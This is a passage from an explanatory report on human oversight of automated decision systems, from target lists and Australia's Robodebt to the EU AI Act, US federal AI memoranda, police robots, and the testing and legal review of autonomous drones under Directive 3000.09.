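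| Did the reviewer record reasons? | Not reported | Not public |
| How often did reviewers say no? | Not reported, but they looked only for women | Not public |

The reviewer needs to see the evidence behind a target's score, because the score alone doesn't show what produced it. For a person, the screen should show the messages, sightings or phone records the software used, and whether anyone has confirmed who holds the phone now. For a building, it should show the latest image and its date. It should also show any evidence against the target, such as an analyst's note that the site has become a school, because a reviewer who sees only what the software used is likely to repeat its mistakes.

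The right amount of time to review a target depends on the case, but an army can work out how much staff time it would need. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, which 100 analysts could finish in eight working days. The officer who told +972 that junior militants weren't worth the manpower was stating a preference about how to use staff. For planned targets like the one in Minab, it is hard to see what would justify less than ten minutes.

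Before the strike, the reviewer should write down why this person or place is a lawful target, in terms that would not fit every other entry on the list. "High score, male voice" and "listed as a military facility" are both too general. A reviewer who has to enter the date of the newest evidence will at least notice if it is seven years old. Written reasons can turn into boilerplate, so someone has to read a sample of them.

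*Rejection rate.* An army can record how often reviewers say no and compare it with the share of wrong targets on the list. Even if every rejection were correct, reviewers could not have caught a larger share of the errors than this:

largest possible share caught = rejection rate / error rate

If 10 per cent of the targets are wrong and reviewers reject 1 per cent, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. On a list of 37,000, they would approve at least 3,330 wrong targets.

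People other than the reviewers have to measure the error rate. A second team could investigate a random sample from the raw evidence without seeing the scores. If the sample had 400 names and the true error rate was 10 per cent, the team's estimate would usually be within three percentage points of it. At half an hour per name, that takes 200 hours, about as long as all the 20-second checks together. The team should also examine some of the rejections, because reviewers with a quota to meet could reject names at random. It has to repeat the investigation whenever someone lowers the threshold or retrains the software. The Israeli sample from the second week of the war, for example, could not be used to judge the list's accuracy after officers had widened it.

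## How does human intervention work in civilian government systems?

Welfare officers who check debt notices, police officers who get a name from face-matching software and border officers who see a risk score all do much the same job as an intelligence officer who checks a target list. But most civilian decisions take effect over days or months, and the people they affect can write in, produce a payslip or go to a tribunal, whereas the crewman under the drone in the example had seven seconds and nobody to appeal to.

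Officials can use this extra time to intervene in ways that a drone operator can't. On Herrmann's scale for decisions about individual cases, an official can reject the software's output until new information arrives, change the decision for one person, or correct the data behind it. Herrmann also describes a plant operator who raises the threshold for a pump alarm and checks whether earlier, correct warnings would still have gone off. A benefits office could similarly test a new fraud threshold on last year's cases before adopting it.

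Appeals are a weaker safeguard than they look, because they only help people who use them:

wrong decisions that stand = wrong decisions × (1 − share who appeal × share of those who win)

Suppose an agency sends out 1,000 wrong debt notices. If 200 recipients appeal and 160 of them win, 840 wrong debts remain. The agency could still cite the 80 per cent success rate on appeal as evidence that people get a fair hearing. Some harm also happens before anyone can appeal, as when police arrest someone because of a false face match.

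### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used software to claim back apparent overpayments of benefits, and relied largely on recipients to find mistakes. Under the scheme, known as Robodebt, the software compared the income that recipients had reported with their tax records. It followed fixed rules and was not AI.

Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. If the recipient didn't supply the missing detail, the software spread the total evenly. For example, a recipient might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly report no income for the other half. The software would divide her A$26,000 by 26 and assign A$1,000 to every fortnight. It would treat this as undeclared income for the fortnights when she was on benefits, and bill her for money she was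 entitled to.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payslips. Robodebt passed most of this work to the recipients, some of whom had to find payslips several years old. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. At half an hour per case, checking that many would have taken about 270 full-time officers.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two mothers gave evidence about sons who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts, and the commission was confident that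 there had been other such deaths. The total is unknown because the welfare agency could not provide a figure.

Some people appealed and won. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal found in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the government neither appealed them nor stopped averaging, so each successful appeal helped one person while others kept receiving letters. The government didn't concede that averaged debts were unlawful until November 2019, when a recipient's case reached the Federal Court.

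Putting a person back at the end of the process would not have been enough, because an officer who saw only "A$1,000 a fortnight" and an approve button would have approved unlawful debts. The earlier checks were useful because officers could get evidence that the computer didn't have. A manager required to stop the scheme after the first few tribunal defeats would have protected far more people than an officer reviewing one file at a time. The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, published explanations and rules that outside experts could examine.

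### What the European and Korean laws require

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has the most detailed rules on what a human overseer must be able to do. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, border control and welfare. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

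- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state"

The fourth ability is probably the most useful in casework, because an official can cancel a debt after the letter has gone out. The fifth needs more thought than it does for a weapon, because stopping a benefits system altogether may leave people without rent money, whereas stopping a drone's attack spares them. In a safe state, the benefits system would continue existing payments and hold new debt notices.

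The second ability is the weakest. In the robot experiments, people who knew that the machine could make mistakes still deferred to it. A system could meet every item on the list even if its overseers caught almost none of its errors, because Article 14 sets no minimum for the share they must find. Another article usefully requires the organisation using the system to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum either.

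Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, the EU or a member state can lift this requirement by law for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to someone losing their liberty, so the exception could remove much of the rule's value.

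None of this applies yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as policing and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, if an army lends a surveillance drone to the police for crowd control, the Act covers the drone's software for that use. South Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI but similarly excludes systems that a presidential decree specifies as used only for national defence or security. People at risk from the most dangerous government systems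 therefore get no protection from either law's oversight rules and have to rely on the law of war and military policy.

### The American memorandum

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the main AI rules for civilian agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, replaced a Biden-era memorandum and kept many of its safeguards. It was still in force in October 2026, when agencies were writing their own policies based on it.

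M-25-21 applies its safeguards to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that many uses qualify, including robot movements that could seriously injure someone, the identification of criminal suspects, risk assessments of asylum seekers and decisions about benefits. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and have someone who didn't develop it review its likely effects. The agency must also train operators, monitor results and provide suitable human oversight. Where practicable, the system must have a fail-safe. People must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the AI.

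The memorandum doesn't require human approval every time. Its example is an automatic safety mechanism that has to act at once to prevent harm. The same need to act quickly is the argument for veto mode on a ship under missile attack.

M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 does, but according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it lacks the rights framework that accompanied its predecessor. M-25-21 also excludes software that follows only human-defined rules, and the EU's AI Act has a similar limit. An American or European Robodebt would therefore probably escape both sets of AI safeguards, although simple arithmetic like Robodebt's division by 26 can do as much damage as a neural network. Laws that cover automated decisions of any kind are better suited to such a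 scheme. The EU's data protection regulation, for instance, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", whether or not the processing involves AI.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what reporters found when they asked 28 of them. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and withdrawn or held back four others. The State Department listed no appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Department of Energy had reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. Homeland Security had published no update, although its officers were using Mobile Fortify, an app that checks a photograph of a face against a database. Reclassifying a use may be correct, but outsiders can't tell whether an agency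 did it because the risk was low or because the paperwork was late.

### When human review becomes an exemption

In August 2026 the federal personnel office, OPM, advised agencies that several uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants, are generally not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes OPM's reasoning that an official who independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work supplies the justification for the decision. The AI's output is then no longer "a principal basis" for the decision, so the agency doesn't have to test the tool beforehand or monitor it for harm.

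OPM is right that a real review changes the basis for a decision, but it assumes the review is real when it would otherwise have had to check. The records look the same whether an official read the whole application or glanced at an AI summary and agreed. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop that a tool that assesses and recommends candidates will probably strongly influence who gets the job and still not be covered by the safeguards.

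Careful review also takes staff. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70 per cent more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of the rise came from NASA counting research projects it had previously left out. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. If other departments are in the same position, a policy that exempts AI because officials review it carefully may rely on staff those departments don't have.

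Homeland Security can bypass safeguards more directly. Its revised AI policy, which took effect in September 2026, lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objects that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public and no expiry date. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's rules for waiving its own safeguards should still apply. Those rules require agencies to recertify such waivers every year, report them to the budget office and publish summaries, but they may not cover waivers of the department's own prohibitions. The department also may not publish the summaries reliably, since Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits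 of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that it already falls short of the administration's minimal standards for disclosing its AI.

### Does oversight make bad systems respectable?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. They took three broad approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials be free to depart from the machine's advice, and some require "meaningful" human input.

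Green argues that all three rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms well. He found that the vast majority of research suggests they cannot do so reliably. He also argues that if the law treats oversight as a safeguard when it doesn't work, it permits agencies to use faulty algorithms they might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. Agencies and their suppliers can then blame junior staff, who end up in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

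One proposal would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm should be used in a high-stakes decision at all, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Adding an overseer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy. The agency would then have to publish this justification and could not use the algorithm until a public review approved it.

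Studies of officials at work offer more mixed evidence for the first criticism. In 2020 De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Besides the score, they had the caller's account and the family's records, while the Patriot crews and Lavender's reviewers had little such additional information. In 2023 Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported three Dutch experiments, one of them with civil servants, and found no general tendency to trust an algorithm more than a human expert. But in one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person. An overseer who did the same would miss errors that affect people who already face prejudice.

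A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, came closest to what Green wants. The court gave a judge an algorithm's risk score in some cases and withheld it in others. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that following the algorithm alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge made. They also found that the score did not measurably improve the accuracy of the judge's bail decisions, so it would have failed Green's test.

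These results weaken the claim that people generally oversee badly and strengthen the case for requiring agencies to test how well their staff do it. The Allegheny workers and the Wisconsin judge might have performed very differently with twice the caseload. A trial before adoption would therefore need realistic staffing, and the agency would need to repeat it after staff cuts. A fair objection is that officials working without software also make mistakes, and a slow approval process could keep a better system out of use. Green's test allows for this if the agency compares the new arrangement with the old one instead of expecting no mistakes.

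### Armed police robots

In Dallas in July 2016, a gunman killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After hours of negotiation, police killed him by detonating about a pound of explosive carried by a bomb-disposal robot. This is widely thought to be the first time American police used a robot to kill someone. The police chief had authorised the plan, an officer steered the robot by remote control, and software made none of the decisions. By the accounts of meaningful human control applied to drones, the police had about as much control as anyone could have.

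The remaining dispute was whether police needed to kill the Dallas gunman. Soldiers at war may attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, but police may generally use lethal force only against a serious and immediate danger. The operator was out of danger, like a drone pilot, which weakens any claim of self-defence. The Dallas police chief replied that any other option would have exposed his officers to grave danger, and the gunman had claimed to have planted bombs. A grand jury declined to charge the officers. An explosive is a crude weapon for a city because its operator cannot aim it at one person in a room and spare the others.

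A California law requires local elected bodies to approve police policies on military-style equipment. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted eight to three for a policy that would let police use robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and that risk outweighed any other available option. Only a few senior officers could authorise it, and only after trying other tactics or concluding that those would fail. The department's robots carried no guns, but police could have fitted them with explosives. A week later, after protests, the board banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to committee.

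The AI rules would not have covered either city's robots, because a person made all the decisions. San Francisco's process was close to the second stage of Green's proposal, a public vote before the police could use the technology. The supervisors also chose a limit that anyone can check. It is much easier to establish whether a police robot has killed someone than whether the officer who authorised its use had exhausted the alternatives.

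## How are these requirements written, tested and approved?

An armed drone should spare civilians, but until someone defines what that means for a particular drone, engineers can't design for it and testers can't fail the drone for not doing it.

Batya Friedman of the University of Washington and her colleagues began developing value-sensitive design, a method for writing such requirements, in the 1990s. Designers ask whom a system affects and what those people value, find out how they experience it, then work out which technical features help or harm those people. The method includes "indirect stakeholders", people who never use the system but live with its effects. The designers of the example drone could interview people who have lived under drones. They might learn that civilians run when they hear a drone, which an operator could mistake for the behaviour of fighters.

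### From a value to three seconds

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, described in 2013 how designers get from a value to something they can build. His hierarchy has values at the top, then norms, which say what people or systems should do, and then requirements that someone can measure. Cages for laying hens were one of his examples. Animal welfare is the value, enough room for each hen is a norm, and a minimum area per bird is the requirement. For the example drone, one branch of the hierarchy might be:

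1. Value: spare civilians.
2. Norm: the operator can call off an attack when civilians appear near the target.
3. Requirement: the drone breaks off within 3 seconds of an abort command.

Each line serves the one above it but does not follow logically from it. A different rule, such as "Never attack within 500 metres of a house", would serve the same value. Because each step is a choice, van de Poel wants designers to state their reasons so that others can challenge them.

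Two testers could disagree about whether a drone had met the third line, because it doesn't define when the clock starts or what "breaks off" means. If the clock starts when the drone receives the command, a drone that passes would still need the 5 seconds, or 140 metres, worked out earlier, because the 3 seconds leave out the one-second delay in the operator's picture and the second the command takes to arrive. If "breaks off" only means that the drone has begun to turn, it may still hit the house next door. A better version would start the clock when the operator presses the button, allow 4 seconds, and require that by then the drone's course clears the target by a stated distance and its warhead is safe.

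The number also needs a reason. Three seconds is how long the example drone takes to turn, so the requirement describes what the drone can already do. Working down from the value gives a different requirement. The crewman who raised his hands had seven seconds. If the operator needs five to notice him and loses two to signal delay, no drone could turn fast enough to save him. Flying the last 200 metres at half speed would take about 14 seconds, leaving the operator nine to notice him after allowing for delay and turning. It would also make the drone easier to shoot down, and a commander may decide against it. The hierarchy at least shows that somebody made this decision, which a reader could not tell from "within 3 seconds" alone.

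### What the requirement leaves out

A drone could obey every abort command in 3 seconds and still kill civilians its operator failed to notice. Other requirements can address part of this problem, but each also loses some of its value.

| Value | Norm | Requirement that someone can test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare civilians | The operator can call off an attack | Breaks off within 3 seconds of a command | Civilians nobody noticed |
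| Spare those who surrender | The drone or operator recognises surrender | Recognises a set share of staged surrenders | Gestures that nobody thought to stage |
| Human agency | A person considers each attack | No attack until the picture has been on screen for 10 seconds | Whether the person thought about it |
| Answerability | Investigators can reconstruct each attack | The system stores the picture, mode and commands with their times | Whether the person blamed had a fair chance |
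| Proportionate force | Expected harm is not excessive for the military gain | None for the whole norm; testers can check the estimate of harm | The weighing itself |

The last row has no complete test because proportionality requires judgement. An army can train commanders to make that judgement and require them to record it, but can't certify it on a test range. Programme managers tend to manage what they can measure, so someone needs the authority to raise the unmeasured values at each review. Value-sensitive design doesn't settle whose values should prevail when they conflict, and critics have long objected to this. If the army wants a fast drone and the villagers want a slow one, the method reveals the conflict but leaves the decision to whoever funds the drone.

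### Testing the whole chain

A manufacturer can test the abort requirement by sending the drone 300 commands on a clear day. That is worth doing, but an ambulance survives only if the operator notices it, the command gets through and the drone obeys. Suppose that operators notice 80 of every 100 ambulances in time, 90 per cent of their commands arrive, and the drone obeys 99 per cent of those:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.71

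The drone passes its own test with a score of 99 per cent, but 29 of the 100 ambulances are still hit. Raising that score to 99.9 per cent would save less than one more ambulance, while training that raised the operators' score from 80 to 90 per cent would save about nine. Testers would miss this difference if they tested only the drone.

The sum also assumes that the parts fail independently, but they often fail together under jamming, and an average from a test range without jamming doesn't show this. Testers therefore need real crews, working at the end of a long shift with as many drones as they would have in war, while another team tries to defeat them.

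Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and requires testers to look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. Unlike weather, an enemy looks for a drone's weaknesses. An enemy who finds a decoy that fools the drone even one time in 1,000 will build many more, so a failure rate measured before the enemy has adapted may be wrong within a month.

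### What 300 clean trials prove

If a drone obeys 300 abort commands out of 300, its true failure rate is unlikely to be zero. The usual calculation finds the highest failure rate, p, at which such a clean run would still happen 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1 per cent

If a system completes 300 independent trials without a failure, testers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. When no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

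| To support a failure rate below | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure | Time for the clean run, at 20 flights a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 4 years |

Whether a 1 per cent failure rate is good enough depends on how often people will rely on the abort. If an army's operators call off 2,000 attacks a year, that rate allows up to 20 of them to continue anyway. A rate of one in 10,000 would allow one every five years, but showing it would take 30,000 flights of the same drone, which few programmes will carry out.

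The trials also have to be independent. Ten flights a day for 30 days make 300 flights, but if the outcome depends on that day's weather or radio conditions, the tester has only 30 independent results. Those support a claim that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent.

A good drone that fails once in 1,000 commands has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 300 commands. If it does fail, an engineer will usually find something unusual about that flight, and a manager with a deadline will want to leave it out of the results. The remaining 299 successes are then much weaker evidence than they seem, unless the testers wrote down beforehand which flights would count.

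Simulation can run 30,000 trials overnight, and the directive calls for modelling and simulation "whenever feasible" when testers check software changes. These trials are very useful for finding failures, but they are weaker evidence that failures are rare, because the simulator includes only the conditions and decoys its programmers thought of, and someone has to fly enough real missions to show that it predicts their results.

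### When the model or the place changes

Test results apply only to the software and conditions tested. Suppose that recognition software picks a wrong target in 0.2 per cent of trials on dry ground and 5 per cent in snow, and that testers run 295 of 300 trials on dry ground. The software has about a 43 per cent chance of completing all 300 without a failure. That result would support certifying an error rate below 1 per cent, although the software would pick a wrong target 5 per cent of the time in a winter campaign fought in snow.

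Retraining has a similar effect. Retraining a neural network to stop it mistaking tractors for tanks changes many of its internal values at once, which may also change how it classifies ambulances. The 300 old trials tested the previous version, so they give some reason to expect similar results but can't simply be counted as trials of the new one.

The directive requires testers to check after each change that critical safety features have not degraded, and to identify any new "operating states". The example drone's operating states could include searching, tracking, attacking and returning. If a change alters how the drone moves between states, for instance by letting it go from "link lost" to "searching", the whole system may need a new operational test.

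But the directive also requires proof that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's software to correct bad behaviour. Both demands are sensible, but they conflict. If a unit gets new software every week and 300 flights take 15 days, each version is obsolete before its trials end. Engineers can reduce this conflict by keeping the safety functions separate from the parts that learn. If the abort runs on its own simple circuit that retraining doesn't change, most of its test results remain valid, and testers can use their flights to test the recognition software. They would still need to check that the two interact as before.

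### Legal review

A state's lawyers should review a new weapon before the state uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result or disclose that a review took place. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of both new and modified weapons.

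A legal review considers the weapon in its normal, expected use. A lawyer reviewing a rifle can learn most of what matters from the bullet. Whether the example drone can distinguish an ambulance from a fighting vehicle depends on the software, the season and the road, so the lawyer has to rely on what the testers found. The most useful approval would often be conditional, such as "lawful in open country, for 30 minutes, with this version of the software". Engineers who then changed the software, or commanders who moved the drone to a town, would have to go back to the lawyer.

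Target-list software such as Lavender may not get a legal review. A state could reasonably treat it as a "means or method of warfare", which would require a review, but the state could also call it an office database, and no outside body would correct that classification.

Britain's internal rules are broader. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024, covers AI throughout British defence, including software that doesn't fire weapons. It puts into practice five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and refer the more serious ones upwards, and senior officers are accountable for responsible AI in their part of the organisation. A British system like Lavender would therefore need an assessment even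 if it weren't classed as a weapon. JSP 936 is more definite about who must consider a risk than about how large a risk is acceptable, so a project team still has to choose its own threshold, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

### The directive's two reviews

Directive 3000.09 sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. When the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023, Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Confusion about this persists inside the department. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official claims that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop.

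Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

At the first review, officials look mostly at designs and plans. They check whether the weapon will let people exercise appropriate judgment, whether it will stay within its limits on area and time, whether it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and whether testing is planned and a preliminary legal review is complete. By the second review, the interface, doctrine and training must "have been demonstrated" to allow that judgment, the tests and the legal review must be finished, and somebody must be monitoring for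 changes in the weapon's data, use or surroundings.

The directive doesn't set a failure rate. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and for a reduction of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and adds that this doesn't mean eliminating risk by never engaging targets. That point is fair, since a drone that never attacks would pass every safety test. But without a set failure rate, two groups of officials could approve very different drones under the same wording.

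Many weapons skip the senior reviews. The table applies the directive's exemptions to some cases.

| Weapon | Senior reviews? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Example drone, approval mode only | No | Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode |
| Example drone that can also run in veto mode, to attack vehicles on a road | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless the crew stops it | No | Supervised, and defends people aboard against objects |
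| Similar gun that also selects people as targets | Yes | The exemption covers only objects |
| Jammer that selects and disables enemy radios | No | Neither lethal nor physically destructive |

A further exemption covers supervised autonomous weapons that attack objects to defend drones and uncrewed vessels already on operations. Unlike the exemption for ships and bases, it isn't limited to intercepting sudden or massed attacks. A unit could perhaps argue that the example drone, in veto mode, needs no senior review if it hunts anti-aircraft vehicles to protect other drones. The drafters probably didn't mean this, and the revised text should rule out this reading. For now, the main safeguard is that programme officials should document why they consider a weapon exempt, before development and again before fielding.

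In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews. The directive's requirements for testing, training and legal review still apply, but no senior official would check that they had been met before the weapon was deployed. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision in the AGORA collection of AI laws and policies, addresses the secrecy of waivers by adding a notification requirement to the law on the secretary of defence.

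Outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it covers.

A report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, offers rare evidence of what happens in practice, though it covers AI projects in general. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early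 stage, and the sample is small. Even if the auditors had chosen the ten at random, the true share of unaligned projects could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The division that teaches the responsible AI tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026.

### The overdue revision

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive. By early December no revised text appeared to be public, so it is unclear what, if anything, has changed.

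The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and blames earlier administrations for undue bureaucracy. But it also requires AI that is reliable, robust, controllable and rigorously tested, and it asked for standard test methods within 120 days, by 3 October. An AI test range is to follow if Congress funds it. The updated directive must be consistent with all of this, which gives its drafters considerable discretion. A classified annex to the memorandum may settle some of the questions this leaves open.

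Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected within a week. Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rushed update could lead to more deaths of civilians and friendly troops. He also argued that American forces depend on allies for bases and overflight rights, which a government might withdraw if its citizens died in an accident. That possibility, he argued, would give an adversary a reason to trick a poorly tested American weapon into causing one. He asked, among other things, whether the Pentagon had assessed that threat and whether its autonomous warfare group had any staff working on civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June, but had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the week after writing.

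Horowitz told the same outlet that he was less worried, because he trusts the armed forces to put reliability first. He is surely right about some failures, since no commander wants a drone that attacks its own side. But the armed forces have less incentive to fix a drone that reliably destroys tanks but occasionally destroys a bus, because the people on the bus have no part in procurement. Horowitz also suggested that Congress could put the central role of human decisions into law.

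### The case for fielding faster

One argument for speed is that the enemy adapts during testing. An army that spends four years flying 30,000 trials may finish with a thoroughly tested drone that jammers defeated three years earlier, and its soldiers die while they wait. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months.

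Owen West and Max Strasiser, who run the Pentagon's new drone effort, Project Agincourt, go further and argue that use is the best test. In a letter of 19 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems grow and which the Pentagon drops, so no system would count as ready from its paperwork alone.

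They have a point, because in combat the enemy adapts in ways a test range can't reproduce, and thousands of missions soon add up to the numbers in the table above. But while a unit knows when its drone has missed a tank, it may never learn that the second vehicle was a taxi, or that an abort arrived too late, unless someone examines every strike. Testing in combat also makes the people on the road subjects of the trial. Early use would be easier to defend where few civilians are present, if the logs were kept and the drone were grounded after a stated number of failures.

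Hegseth's rules for weapons that shoot down drones show how approval could be made faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes his memo of 28 September, which calls for lawyers to review such weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Under the memo, one service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials should grant interim approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk, and anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

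These weapons are a favourable case, because their intended targets have no one aboard and the drones they stop may kill people. Sharing test results makes sense while the setting stays the same. But a system that worked in an empty desert may mistake small aircraft for drones near an airport, so the definition of a "material change" matters a great deal. The Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 also had a defensive weapon and faced a real threat. Recording the risk of inaction is reasonable if officials record the risk of action just as carefully. Officials who must explain every refusal but no approvals will find it easier to approve.

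### Congress and the new command

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of Directive 3000.09 into its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027. If those provisions became law, a defence secretary could no longer change them without Congress. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would make the review process law and set criteria for testing. Weapons would need a way for people to supervise them and to intervene or end an engagement, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. A fire-and-forget missile could have trouble meeting these requirements if the final wording is that broad.

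The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which may be its most valuable part. Near misses happen much more often than disasters, so they reveal a weakness after fewer missions, and one unit's near miss could warn the others. The draft leaves the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined, as the directive does, and the committee endorses the Pentagon's wider use of autonomous weapons.

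Much of the work would go to the Pentagon's independent test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. Under the existing directive, that office oversees standards for realistic tests and approves the test plans of major programmes. A law that gave the office more to check after such a cut could increase the number of certificates while reducing the amount of testing.

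The House committee's version tells the Pentagon to update the directive but leaves most of the details to the department. As of 17 November, the two chambers still had to agree on a text and pass it, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in the new Congress. In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill to be settled together with the defence budget, which is in dispute.

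Hegseth wants an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, and that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* holds that the president can create one under existing law, though the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and its special powers over budgets and buying may need legislation. The planners appear ready to proceed without new legislation, since they write in their memo of 30 November that Hegseth can delegate his existing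 powers instead.

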